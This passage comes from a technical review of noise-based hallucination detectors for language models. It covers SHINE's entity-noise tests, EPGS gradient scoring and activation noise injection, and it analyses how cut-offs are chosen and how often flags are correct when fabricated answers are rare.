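| Type of answer | Number of answers | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
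|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 12 | 0.92 |
| Misaligned | 12 | 1.36 |
| Fabricated | 12 | 0.21 |

The predictions for aligned answers changed more than four times as much as those for fabricated ones. In an answer about Mucinex, a medicine for congestion, divergence was high at "respiratory" and "sinus", the words that depend on knowing the drug. Divergence was near zero for most tokens in the fabricated answers.

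The later weighting for unlikely names did not cause this gap, because the noise was equal, and neither did differences in wording, because the questions shared the same templates. But the sample is small. The aligned and misaligned answers concern the same 12 subjects, so the comparison is between 12 real names and 12 invented ones, in one model.

Misaligned answers moved the most, even though they contradict what the model learned, because the KL divergence covers every possible next word, not just the one in the answer. If an answer puts the pika on the Great Plains, the model may still assign high probability to words about rocks and mountains at the next position, and noise on the name lowers that probability.

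The earlier words of the answer may account for the rest of the difference. In a correct answer about the red kite, words such as "carrion" still support the right continuation after noise makes the bird's name unreadable. In a misaligned answer, the earlier words support a wrong continuation, so the name may be the only thing that leads the model to expect the right one. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it might not apply to errors a model makes without being told to contradict the facts.

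### Other tests of how much an answer depends on its input

If made-up text depends less on the question, removing the whole question should reveal this too. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, start from that assumption. They run an answer through the model with and without its question Q, and add up the divergences over the answer's tokens A_1 to A_n:

D = Σ KL( P(A_i | Q) ‖ P(A_i | no question) ).

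They expect D to be smaller for hallucinations, but they found a single number like this too imprecise for detection, so their method, EGH, uses D only as a starting point. It gives a small classifier, trained on labelled answers, both the difference between the answer's internal vectors in the two runs and the gradient of the divergence. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, EGH scored 97.19 with Llama 2 7B, using 10% of the data for training. This score shows that the two inputs are useful to a trained classifier, but not that hallucinations have a smaller D.

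Removing the whole question may also be too crude a test for the errors SHINE is meant to detect. Removing "What is the habitat of Hornoda?" takes away the word "habitat" as well as the name, so the model's predictions for deserts and the Middle East could change considerably even though it has no information about the animal. SHINE leaves most of the generic wording readable, so it comes closer to measuring dependence on the subject alone.

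In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) also expect the model's internal vectors to shift more for true answers. Their method adds a learned disturbance after the answer and measures the shift as one minus the cosine similarity. They train both the generator of the disturbance and an encoder for the vectors on answers labelled as true or hallucinated. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they report an AUROC 4.78 points above the best earlier method's.

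That result points in the same direction as SHINE's but supports it only weakly. The training objective rewards large shifts for true answers and small shifts for hallucinated ones, so it partly creates the pattern that the detector later measures. SHINE's pilot had no such training, so its gap is more informative despite the small sample.

Machine translation provides a counterexample. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether translation models draw less on the source sentence when they hallucinate. They misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted stray tokens in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which this turned a good Chinese translation into one unrelated to the source. They then estimated how much of each prediction came from the source and how much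 from the translation so far.

The hallucinated translations drew slightly *more* on the source, by about 0.1 on a scale where the two shares add up to 1. An earlier study found the opposite, but with text that its researchers forced on the model. The hallucinations that Xu and colleagues collected also differed in that a few source words dominated, and their influence hardly changed from one output word to the next.

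The study by Xu and colleagues doesn't refute SHINE. Translation models receive the full content as input, whereas a question about the pika requires the model to recall facts. Xu and colleagues also traced contributions through the network instead of measuring the effect of removing a name. But their result rules out a general law that hallucinated text depends less on its input. The relationship needs testing for each kind of task, and the evidence for SHINE comes from questions about named subjects.

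### Whether noise is a fair way to hide a name

Gaussian noise produces embeddings that a model never saw in training, so its predictions might change because the input is strange, not because the name is missing. Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined this problem in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by comparing noise to swapping a name for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum".

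They repeated causal tracing on 145 pairs of prompts. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect of restoring GPT-2 XL's middle layers peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in other names instead, the peak was much weaker. Across their settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise. However, on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper result, so noise does not always exaggerate the effect.

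In a simpler task, Zhang and Nanda found that noise can disrupt a model's mechanism as well as hide information. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", and certain attention heads normally gave 58% of their attention to Mary. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads switched to John. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, giving 26% to Mary and 21% to John. They therefore recommend replacing names where suitable replacements exist, and using noise only as a fallback.

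This objection is less serious for SHINE than for causal tracing. The pilot added equally strange noise to real and invented names, yet predictions about the invented names barely changed. If strangeness alone caused the effect, those predictions should have changed about as much as predictions about the real names. The invented names therefore serve as a control, but an imperfect one, because a known name may trigger mechanisms that noise is especially likely to disrupt.

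If a tester replaced "Pika" with "Marmot", the predictions might hardly change, because marmots also live in rocky mountain areas. A correct answer would then look fabricated. Using a desert animal instead would change the predictions much more. A tester could average over many replacements, but each would need to fit the sentence, and the result would partly measure how much the chosen animals differ from the pika.

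Meng and colleagues also tried somewhat more natural noise, with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, so that it varied most in the directions in which real tokens vary most. This noise had a smaller effect than their standard noise, but the effect was still large enough for tracing. The same change would be easy to make in SHINE and would show whether its results depend on noise in unnatural directions.

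### What small and large noise measure

A little noise and a lot of noise measure different things. Let e be the embedding of a name, P_e(t) the probability the model gives to token t, and ε a small disturbance. The divergence KL(P_e ‖ P_(e+ε)) has its minimum at ε = 0, where its slope must be zero, so the first term that matters is quadratic:

KL(P_e ‖ P_(e+ε)) ≈ ½ · εᵀ F ε, where F = Σ P_e(t) · g_t g_tᵀ.

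Here g_t is the gradient of ln P_e(t) with respect to the embedding, meaning the direction and rate at which the log-probability of token t changes. The matrix F is the Fisher information. If every coordinate of the noise is independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the products of different coordinates average to zero and the squares average to σ². This leaves

E[KL] ≈ ½ · σ² · trace(F) = ½ · σ² · Σ P_e(t) · ‖g_t‖².

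The trace is the sum of F's diagonal entries. Small noise therefore measures local sensitivity, or how steeply the predictions change near the name's original embedding. Doubling the noise quadruples the expected divergence, as long as the approximation holds.

When the noise is large, the original embedding becomes a negligible part of the vector. Models such as Llama and Mistral rescale their vectors before each main step, so the vector's direction matters most, and that direction is now nearly random. The expected divergence approaches the average of KL(P_e ‖ P_r), where r is a random vector in place of the name. This is close to deleting the name, although r still occupies its position. The divergence then measures how much the original prediction depended on the name being present.

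A toy example shows that the two measures can rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model chooses between two words, giving one a probability of 0.99 when the question contains a known name and giving each 0.5 when the name is unknown. Either way, small noise shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. For two options, the small-noise formula becomes ½ · p(1 − p) · 0.2². Suppose also that large noise erases the name, and that the rest of the question supports both words equally.

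| Name | Original probability | KL with small noise | Probability with large noise | KL with large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under small noise, the unknown name's prediction moves 25 times as much as the known name's, because a probability near 0.5 changes easily and one near 1 does not. Under large noise, only the known name's prediction moves. A detector that treats a small change as a sign of a made-up answer would therefore be right with large noise and wrong with small noise. Real models may not behave this way, since small noise on an unknown name may also have little effect, but a result at one noise level does not carry over to another.

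The experiments suggest that SHINE works by hiding the name, and that calling it a measure of local sensitivity would be misleading. When Meng and colleagues reduced their noise from three standard deviations to one, its effect on the correct answer became very small. SHINE similarly did worse at 5σ0 than at 10σ0. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, a method that adds up local sensitivities, but the resulting maps were scattered and did not pick out the last token of the name.

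### Noise inside the model

Other detectors treat instability as a sign of error. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) leave the question unchanged and add noise to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. They then generate several answers and measure how much the answers differ. The more they differ, the more likely the majority answer is to be wrong.

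Liu and colleagues reason that the same training data could have produced many slightly different models. If all of them give the same answer, the data supports it well. Training many models would be far too expensive, so they imitate them by adding noise to the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. This has nearly the same effect as slightly changing some of the model's parameters, and several versions with different noise can run in one batch.

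They first tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They drew random values between 0 and 0.07 and added them in layers 20 to 32, using the same draw in every layer so that the disturbances would not cancel out. For each problem, they generated ten answers and calculated the entropy of the final numbers. For example, the entropy of three answers of 3, 3 and 4 is about 0.64 nats, and it is zero if all three agree.

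With random sampling at a temperature of 0.5, the entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.716. Adding the noise raised this to 0.761 and did not reduce the model's accuracy, which was 24.1% with noise and 23.6% without. Wrong answers still varied more than right ones when there was no random sampling and all the variation came from the noise. The two sources of variation correlated at only 0.58, which helps explain why they worked better together.

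Liu and colleagues slightly disturb the model's calculations, while SHINE hides the subject of the question. In the arithmetic test, the numbers in the problem stay readable and the noise is mild enough for the model to solve as many problems as before, so a sound answer should stay the same. With SHINE, an answer based on knowledge of the subject should change. For example, a model that knows where the pika lives should still answer "mountains" when its calculations are slightly disturbed, but not when the word "pika" is unreadable.

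Liu and colleagues compare several final answers, while SHINE compares predictions for one fixed text. An invented biography could trigger both warnings, because a model may name different films each time it writes about the same unknown director, yet base every list on the word "filmmaker". Its probability is then spread over many films, so the answers disagree, but noise on the director's name barely changes those probabilities.

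### What EPGS does

EPGS, a gradient-based detector from Liew and colleagues, targets stubborn hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly. Comparing samples does little to detect these, because the samples agree. Liew and colleagues argue that a small change to the model's parameters should leave a well-supported fact likely but make a memorised error much less likely. The loss is low when an answer is probable, so they describe the fact as lying in a flat valley of the loss function and the error in a sharp one.

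The detector works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program finds the main name in the answer. For "Who directed Inception?", that would be Christopher Nolan.
2. EPGS adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the whole question.
3. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the name's tokens, with and without noise, for the parameters in the model's last block of layers.

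If g is the gradient without noise and g′ the gradient with noise, the score is

S = ‖g‖ · ( 1 − cos(g, g′) ).

The first factor is the length of the clean gradient. The second is zero if both gradients point the same way and grows as their directions diverge. A high score suggests a hallucination.

To test EPGS on stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions on which the answers agreed in meaning. The task was then to tell consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. They compared EPGS with six other detectors, and these were the AUROCs:

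| Model | Questions | EPGS | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS scored highest in every comparison, with a clear lead on SQuAD and small leads elsewhere. At an AUROC around 0.7, many errors still rank below correct answers, but these are the hardest cases for detectors that look for disagreement.

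The lead also depends on the method used to grade answers. These results are based on BERTScore, which compares meaning. In a broader test that included inconsistent answers, EPGS came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when Liew and colleagues graded answers with BERTScore, but in only six when they used word overlap. They attribute the difference to correct paraphrases that word overlap counts as errors.

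### Why its explanation falls short

Liew and colleagues support EPGS with a theorem that relates the gradient under noise to the sharpness of the valley. The theorem assumes that the clean gradient is zero, as it would be at the bottom of the valley. But the score has the length of the clean gradient as a factor, so every answer would score zero if the assumption held. In practice the clean gradient is not zero, because training minimises the average loss over a huge amount of text and not the loss on each answer. The detector can therefore work, but the theorem does not explain why.

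The theorem also gives only an upper limit. Roughly, the gradient under noise can be no larger than the sharpness times the size of an equivalent change in the parameters, so a sharp valley allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one.

A more ordinary explanation for at least part of the result is that the clean gradient reflects how confident the model is. Suppose again that the model is choosing between two words. If it gives its answer a probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, and the curvature is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, both are about 0.01. At p = 0.85, the slope is 0.15 and the curvature is about 0.13. The less certain answer has a much larger gradient and curvature, even though both answers would usually look consistent across five samples.

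The most direct evidence for the theory comes from Liew and colleagues, who measured the sharpness for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with a probability above 80%. The errors were on average 2.5 times as sharp, and the EPGS score correlated strongly with sharpness (0.855). But confidence could still vary between 80% and 100%, and those differences could raise both sharpness and the EPGS score.

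However, EPGS did better on stubborn errors than detectors based on token probabilities, so it may measure something besides confidence. Part of its advantage could come from using only the name in the answer. Without that restriction, its AUROC for Llama 2 on Natural Questions fell from 0.695 to 0.613 in the broader test. Ranking the same answers by the probability of the name alone, and then by the clean gradient alone, would show how much the noise adds.

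The noise is also large. At the default setting of 0.1, its length is 8.5 times that of the original embeddings for Llama 2 7B, 14 times for Llama 3 8B and 47 times for Mistral 7B. The cosine similarities to the original would be about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02, so very little of the question remains. The ratios are large because each coordinate of the noise is large relative to the embedding's. Liew and colleagues attribute them to the thousands of dimensions in an embedding, but adding dimensions lengthens the noise and the embedding by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. An argument about the immediate neighbourhood of a valley doesn't apply when the noise moves the input this far.

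Performance also varies unevenly with the noise level. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the AUROC is 0.69 at the default setting but higher with much weaker or much stronger noise. A simple explanation based on either local sensitivity or deletion would not predict this dip. The default was the worst of the four settings in four of six combinations of model and dataset, so Liew and colleagues evidently did not choose it to flatter their main results.

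They also tried putting a short text before the question instead of adding noise. "Please answer this:" produced the same six AUROCs as the noise, to four decimal places. A copying error seems likely, because two such different disturbances would hardly agree so closely by chance, and other numbers in the same table repeat across columns. If the rest of the table is sound, even "I just drank a coffee." gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the same as the noise to two decimal places. The choice of disturbance would then matter little, as one would expect if the results depended mostly on the clean gradient.

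### Why the direction reverses

These detectors differ in what they disturb, in what they measure and in which result counts as a warning:

| Method | What it disturbs | What it measures | Warning sign | Trains on labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE's Model Knowledge Test | Names and noun phrases in the question, and their copies in the answer | Change in next-token predictions | Small change | No, but its cut-off needs labels |
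| Hu and colleagues | Whole question, by removing it | Internal vectors and gradients | Learned by a classifier | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Text after the answer | Shift in internal vectors | Small shift | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations inside the model | Disagreement among new answers | Large disagreement | No |
| EPGS | Whole question, by adding noise | Clean gradient and its change in direction | High score | No |

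The strength of the noise doesn't explain the reversal in every case. The contrast between SHINE and the noise injection of Liu and colleagues fits the idea that mild noise tests whether an answer is robust, while strong noise tests whether it depends on the subject. EPGS doesn't fit this idea. It uses a base scale of 0.1, as the 2024 version of SHINE did. For Llama 2 7B, this is about 8.5 times the typical size of an embedding coordinate, close to the 10σ0 in SHINE's later version. SHINE then reduces the noise for most names, so EPGS often uses more noise than SHINE does.

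The absolute noise level is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model's embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the noise for causal tracing as 0.094, while Meng and colleagues needed 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J to match the size of those models' embeddings. But EPGS and SHINE both use strong noise on the model families they share.

A better explanation is that EPGS also measures the size of the clean gradient, which it multiplies by a factor for how far noise turns that gradient. Suppose strong noise makes the question unreadable and turns the gradient for a correct answer through a right angle, so the second factor is 1. If the model was very sure of the answer, the clean gradient might be 0.01, for a score of 0.01. Suppose the gradient for a stubborn error turns less, for a factor of 0.5, but its clean gradient is 0.15. The error scores 0.075,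 so EPGS correctly ranks it as more suspicious even though noise turned its gradient less.

On this reading, the two detectors need not contradict each other. The model's prediction of a well-known fact can depend heavily on the fact's subject, so SHINE measures a large change, while the clean gradient is still small because the model was confident before any noise was added. The detectors can also disagree for a good reason when a model has learned a false statement about a real person. Noise on the person's name may change the model's predictions a great deal, so SHINE's Model Knowledge Test would correctly show that the model has information about the person, while EPGS might still flag the answer.

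This explanation is an inference, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Liew and colleagues compared the two methods. A direct test would take the same answers from one model, add the same noise to the same names, and record the KL divergence and both factors of the EPGS score. If the explanation is right, fabricated answers should show small divergences regardless of their gradients, and the clean gradient should account for most of EPGS's success. If the change in gradient direction separates errors from facts just as well by itself, the explanation would be wrong, and sharpness would account for more of that success.

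## Setting the cut-off and checking answers about known subjects

An answer counts as fabricated if its Model Knowledge Score falls below a chosen cut-off. Answers that score above the cut-off go on to the Alignment Test, which checks for errors about subjects the model knows.

### The largest gap

The procedure starts with two groups of scored answers, one fabricated and one about known subjects. For a possible cut-off x, let F(x) be the share of fabricated answers that score x or less, and G(x) the share of the other answers that do. F(x) is then the share of fabricated answers the test would catch, and G(x) is the share of the others it would wrongly flag. SHINE uses the cut-off with the largest difference:

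τ = argmax_x ( F(x) − G(x) ).

The largest gap between the cumulative distributions F and G is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which statisticians normally use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

Suppose five fabricated answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 nats, and five answers about known subjects score 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0.

| Cut-off | Fabricated answers caught, F | Other answers flagged, G | Gap |
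|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The largest gap is 0.8, at a cut-off of 0.65. Any value between 0.6 and 0.7 would work equally well, and 0.65 is the midpoint.

Adding a few examples can change the cut-off a lot. If two more fabricated answers scored 1.1 and 1.25, a cut-off of 0.65 would catch four of the seven, for a gap of 0.57. A cut-off just above 1.25 would catch all seven but also flag two of the five other answers, for a gap of 0.6. The rule would then nearly double the cut-off.

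### How stable the cut-off is

For Llama 2, Lee and colleagues arrived at a cut-off of 0.99 nats on the questions about real and invented things, where the gap was 0.82, and 1.01 nats on the biographies. These cut-offs are encouragingly close, given that biographies are much longer than the other answers and longer answers tend to score lower. In the 2024 version, the cut-offs were 0.023 and 0.198, which differ by a factor of more than eight.

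These values apply only to the exact procedure that produced them. The pilot with 36 answers weighted the noise differently and averaged over nearly all the tokens instead of the top half. Aligned text in that pilot averaged 0.92 nats, which a cut-off of 0.99 would classify as fabricated.

Lee and colleagues also recalculated the first cut-off using only part of the validation data, the half of the labelled answers that they set aside for choosing cut-offs:

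| Share of validation data | Cut-off (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.31 |
| 40% | 1.66 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.99 |

They conclude that halving the data has little effect, and the cut-off stays between 0.88 and 0.99 when at least half of the roughly 540 answers are used. However, subsets that large share most of their answers with the full set, so their cut-offs would be fairly similar anyway. With 40% of the answers, or about 215, the cut-off was still 1.66.

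An unstable cut-off doesn't always hurt accuracy. If few answers score between 0.99 and 1.66, cut-offs at those two values will classify nearly all answers the same way. Lee and colleagues tried five different splits of the data into validation and test halves, and the results varied only marginally. They give no accuracy figures for the smaller samples, though, so it is unclear how much a cut-off of 0.31 or 1.66 would have hurt accuracy.

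Medical researchers have studied the same rule as the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is F, the share of cases caught, and specificity is 1 − G, the share of non-cases not flagged, so the index equals F − G. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues drew random samples from the records of 44,503 people who had taken a depression questionnaire. The best cut-off for the whole group was 8 points. In 1,000 samples of 100 people, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and in samples of 1,000 people it ranged from 5 to 11.

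The small samples also overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Only about 10% of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases. A third of SHINE's examples are fabricated, so its cut-off should be more stable at the same sample size. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off in advance, the overstatement almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues avoid most of it by choosing the cut-off on one half of the data and measuring accuracy on the other.

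A tester with only a few hundred labelled answers can draw many random samples from them, with replacement, and calculate the cut-off for each. If the cut-offs range from 0.3 to 1.7, any single one is unreliable.

Using more data to set the cut-off won't help if the questions are too different from the ones the detector will be used on. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, chose cut-offs for 19 detectors so that each would catch a given share of errors, then measured how far the actual share was from that target. When they chose the cut-offs on trivia questions and tested them on other trivia questions, most detectors missed the target by less than 5 percentage points. When they chose the cut-offs on arithmetic problems or a different set of factual questions, 15 of the 19 missed by more than 10 points in at least one comparison.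 For one detector that uses Llama 3 8B's internal activations, the miss grew from 4 points to almost 30.

SHINE was not among the 19, but it has the same weakness in principle. Its scores depend on answer length, the spelling of the name and the noise scale, all of which can change between a benchmark and real use. The labelled examples should therefore resemble the questions users will ask, and the cut-off needs to be set again for each new model.

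### Whether the method is still zero-resource

SHINE is "zero-resource" only when it runs, because setting it up takes outside facts and labelled examples. Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia to decide which questions Llama 2 could answer, and they chose the noise scale and three other settings to give the best results.

The method still requires much less fitting than a trained detector. The Model Knowledge Test fits one cut-off and the Alignment Test fits two, while a classifier fits thousands of parameters or more. Having so few numbers to adjust makes the method less able to fit quirks of the examples.

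Fabricated examples are also easy to produce, because any answer about an invented subject is fabricated by definition. Jung and Gonen's fake names can serve as the subjects, and include 25,890 entities and a larger number of technical terms. Checking that a name is invented, however, requires outside information. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, ran a web search for each generated name and kept only those with no results. It also used two models to invent names and a third to combine them, because models can often identify their own invented names as nonexistent.

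Examples of known subjects are harder to collect, but collecting them may not require an encyclopaedia. For the biographies, Lee and colleagues had the model write about a person, removed the name from the text and asked the model to guess who it was. A correct guess suggests that the model knows the person well. They then checked individual facts against an outside source, but only to separate aligned from misaligned text. Setting the first cut-off doesn't require that distinction, so the guessing test might be enough.

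Invented names may make the test too easy. Real users are more likely to ask about an obscure person than about something invented like the Hornoda, and the model may know a little about that person. People who rated Jung and Gonen's invented entities found them about as plausible as real ones but less specific. Lee and colleagues' biographies are closer to real use because the fabricated ones pair real, little-known names with the wrong job. Anyone setting a cut-off should include some obscure real subjects, even though they take more work to label.

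### Why most flags can be wrong

On the test half of the questions about real and invented things, the Model Knowledge Test caught about 88% of Llama 2's fabricated answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. The gap is 75 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 82 points on the data used to set the cut-off. The likelihood that a flagged answer is fabricated also depends on how common fabricated answers are.

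Suppose 5% of a model's answers are fabricated. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are fabricated and the test catches 44 of them. It also flags about 124 of the 950 others. Of the 168 flags, only 44 are right, or about 26%. In general, if π is the share of fabricated answers,

share of flags that are right = 0.88π / ( 0.88π + 0.13(1 − π) ).

| Fabricated answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
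| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 33% (as in the benchmark) | 77% |

An unflagged answer is much less likely to be fabricated than a flagged one, so the test is better at ruling out fabrication than at confirming it. If 5% of the 1,000 answers are fabricated, about 832 pass, and only 6 of those (0.7%) are fabricated.

The true share of fabricated answers depends on the users and the model. Suppose a tenth of all questions concern subjects that the model doesn't know, and it answers all the others. If it made up answers to 7.3% of the questions about unknown subjects, as Llama 3.1 8B did with the subjects Jung and Gonen invented, about 0.8% of its answers would be fabricated. At Gemma 3 12B's rate of 73.3%, about 7.5% would be. With the same detection rates, about 5% of flagged answers would be fabricated for the first model and 36% for the second.

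*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models on fictional researchers, founders and papers, and found that frontier models almost always refused to answer, while smaller open-weight models were more likely to make things up. Outsiders can run SHINE only on open-weight models, so they are likely to use it on models that make things up more often.

The same arithmetic limits programs that look for made-up citations in research papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared 13 independent checkers. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 48% of false citations and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. At a realistic rate of 2% false citations, only about 16% of its flags would be right. They conclude that a person has to review every flag.

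The largest-gap rule takes no account of any of this. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that the rule implicitly treats a missed positive case as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the share of cases that are positive. On SHINE's benchmark, where a third of the answers are fabricated, a missed fabrication counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. When 5% are fabricated, the same cut-off makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad. That may be right for medical advice, but hardly for trivia questions. Smits objects only to using the rule by default.

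A better approach is to estimate the two costs and choose the cut-off that minimises

C_miss · π · (1 − F(x)) + C_alarm · (1 − π) · G(x).

In the example with ten scores, raising the cut-off from 0.65 to 1.25 catches the last fabricated answer but also flags two of the five answers that aren't fabricated. If 5% of answers are fabricated, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

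If the harm from each kind of error is too hard to estimate, a tester can fix the false-alarm rate instead. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) reports how well its detector works with false alarms held at 10%. For SHINE, this would mean setting the cut-off at the score that 10% of answers about known subjects fall below, which requires no fabricated examples. But 10% is high when fabrication is rare. If 5% of answers are fabricated and the detector catches 88% of them, the false-alarm rate can be no more than about 4.6% for at least half of the flags to be right. A cut-off strict enough to reach that rate would also catch fewer fabricated answers, so the actual limit is lower still.

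### The Alignment Test

Answers that pass the first cut-off are supposed to be about subjects the model knows. The Alignment Test again adds noise to the entities, this time weighted by attention alone. Instead of comparing whole distributions, it measures how the noise changes the probability of each word that is actually in the answer. For answer token t_i, with original distribution P_i and noisy distribution Q_i, the change is

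ΔP_i = Q_i(t_i) − P_i(t_i).

Noise makes some words more likely, because probabilities have to add up to one and whatever one word loses, others gain. Suppose the model gives "rocky" a probability of 0.6 and "open" a probability of 0.05 after "Pika is found in". Noise on the name obscures which animal the sentence is about, which removes the information that had kept the probability of "open" low. "Rocky" might fall to 0.15 and "open" might rise to 0.2, since plenty of animals live in open country. The change is then −0.45 for "rocky" in the aligned answer and +0.15 for "open" in the misaligned answer, which puts the pika in open steppe.

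Not every token in a misaligned answer becomes more likely. Many are ordinary words, and others follow from an earlier mistake. Once "open" is in the text, for example, "steppe" may be likely with or without the noise. The test therefore averages only the largest changes:

AS = (1/m) · (ΔP_(1) + ΔP_(2) + … + ΔP_(m)), with m = ⌈0.1 · N⌉.

Here AS is the Alignment Score, ΔP_(1) is the largest change and N is the number of tokens in the answer. The score uses the top tenth of the tokens, compared with the top half for the Model Knowledge Score. It then needs two cut-offs:

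- If AS is below the lower cut-off, the answer is aligned.
- If AS is above the upper cut-off, it is misaligned.
- If AS lies in between, SelfCheckGPT decides by comparing the answer with several new ones from the same model.

For Llama 2 on the questions about real and invented things, the lower cut-off was 0.00 and the upper one 0.14. Suppose a misaligned answer has 20 tokens, so the score is the average of the two largest changes. If those are 0.17 and 0.15, the score is 0.16 and the test classifies the answer as misaligned. If the largest changes in an aligned answer are 0.03 and 0.01, the score is 0.02, which is between the cut-offs, so the answer goes to SelfCheckGPT. With a lower cut-off of zero, the test can clear an answer only if its largest changes average zero or less, and in an answer of any length a few tokens will probably gain a little by chance.

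The upper cut-off can miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Noise can raise a token's probability P_i(t_i) by at most 1 − P_i(t_i). If every token in a wrong answer had a probability above 0.86 before the noise, no increase could exceed 0.14, and the test could never classify the answer as misaligned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* documents confident errors of this kind, which SelfCheckGPT is also unlikely to catch.

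The examples behind the two cut-offs were probably easier to detect than real errors. Text written to contradict the facts often contains words that the model would otherwise have given a very low probability. In one misaligned biography, Anna May Wong is the first Asian-American actress to travel to the moon, and in another the film director Ram Gopal Varma is an alien. Such words have much more room to gain probability than a plausible wrong date, which the model may already have rated nearly as likely as the right one.

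Other detectors also have trouble with false answers about known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained detectors on a Llama model's internal vectors and varied the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. When false answers were unconnected with what the model knew about the subject, the detector caught over 83% of errors at the strictest setting and cleared over 96% of correct answers. When false answers were associated with the subject, the share of errors it caught fell from 70% to 43%, while the share of correct answers it cleared rose only from 58% to 77%. Errors that draw on real knowledge of a subject produce internal vectors much like those of correct answers, so no cut-off separates the two cleanly.

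### Speed and accuracy

The Alignment Test runs before SelfCheckGPT to save time, since its noisy passes take under two seconds per answer and SelfCheckGPT takes about 60. The time saved depends on how many answers fall between the two cut-offs, which is controlled by a setting called k_eff. Lee and colleagues tried four values of k_eff on the 322 answers from Llama 2 that reached the second stage. (They also give the total as 332, which fits the rates of 88% and 13% better, but the difference hardly matters.) The last column estimates the average time per answer, assuming 2 seconds for every answer and another 60.44 for each one that goes to SelfCheckGPT.

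| k_eff | Answers sent to SelfCheckGPT | Accuracy | Estimated average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 (9%) | 77.08% | 8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 160 (50%) | 82.26% | 32 seconds |
| 0.2 | 256 (80%) | 83.21% | 50 seconds |
| 0.1 | 284 (88%) | 83.69% | 55 seconds |

At the most accurate setting, SelfCheckGPT still handles 88% of the answers, and SHINE saves less than a tenth of the time at this stage. At the fastest setting, accuracy drops by 6.6 percentage points, to just above the best earlier method's 76.69%. The figure of under two seconds describes the noisy passes, not the procedure that gave the best accuracy, because the average could be that low only if almost no answers needed SelfCheckGPT.

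The setting of 0.5 looks like the best compromise. Compared with the most accurate setting, it sends 124 fewer answers to SelfCheckGPT and loses only 1.4 points. The first stage also saves some time not shown in the table, because answers it flags as fabricated never reach SelfCheckGPT.

Passing only unclear cases to a slower method works well if the first method can settle most of them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues used a rule-based program to check citations against databases and left only the unclear ones to a language model. The program decided 86% of the citations. Together, the program and the model caught 99% of false citations and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones, though Kim and colleagues had developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat these results as an upper bound. Looking up a citation is easier than SHINE's task, but the comparison still suggests that the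 Alignment Test, at its most accurate setting, leaves too many cases undecided to be a fast replacement for SelfCheckGPT.

### What to do after each verdict

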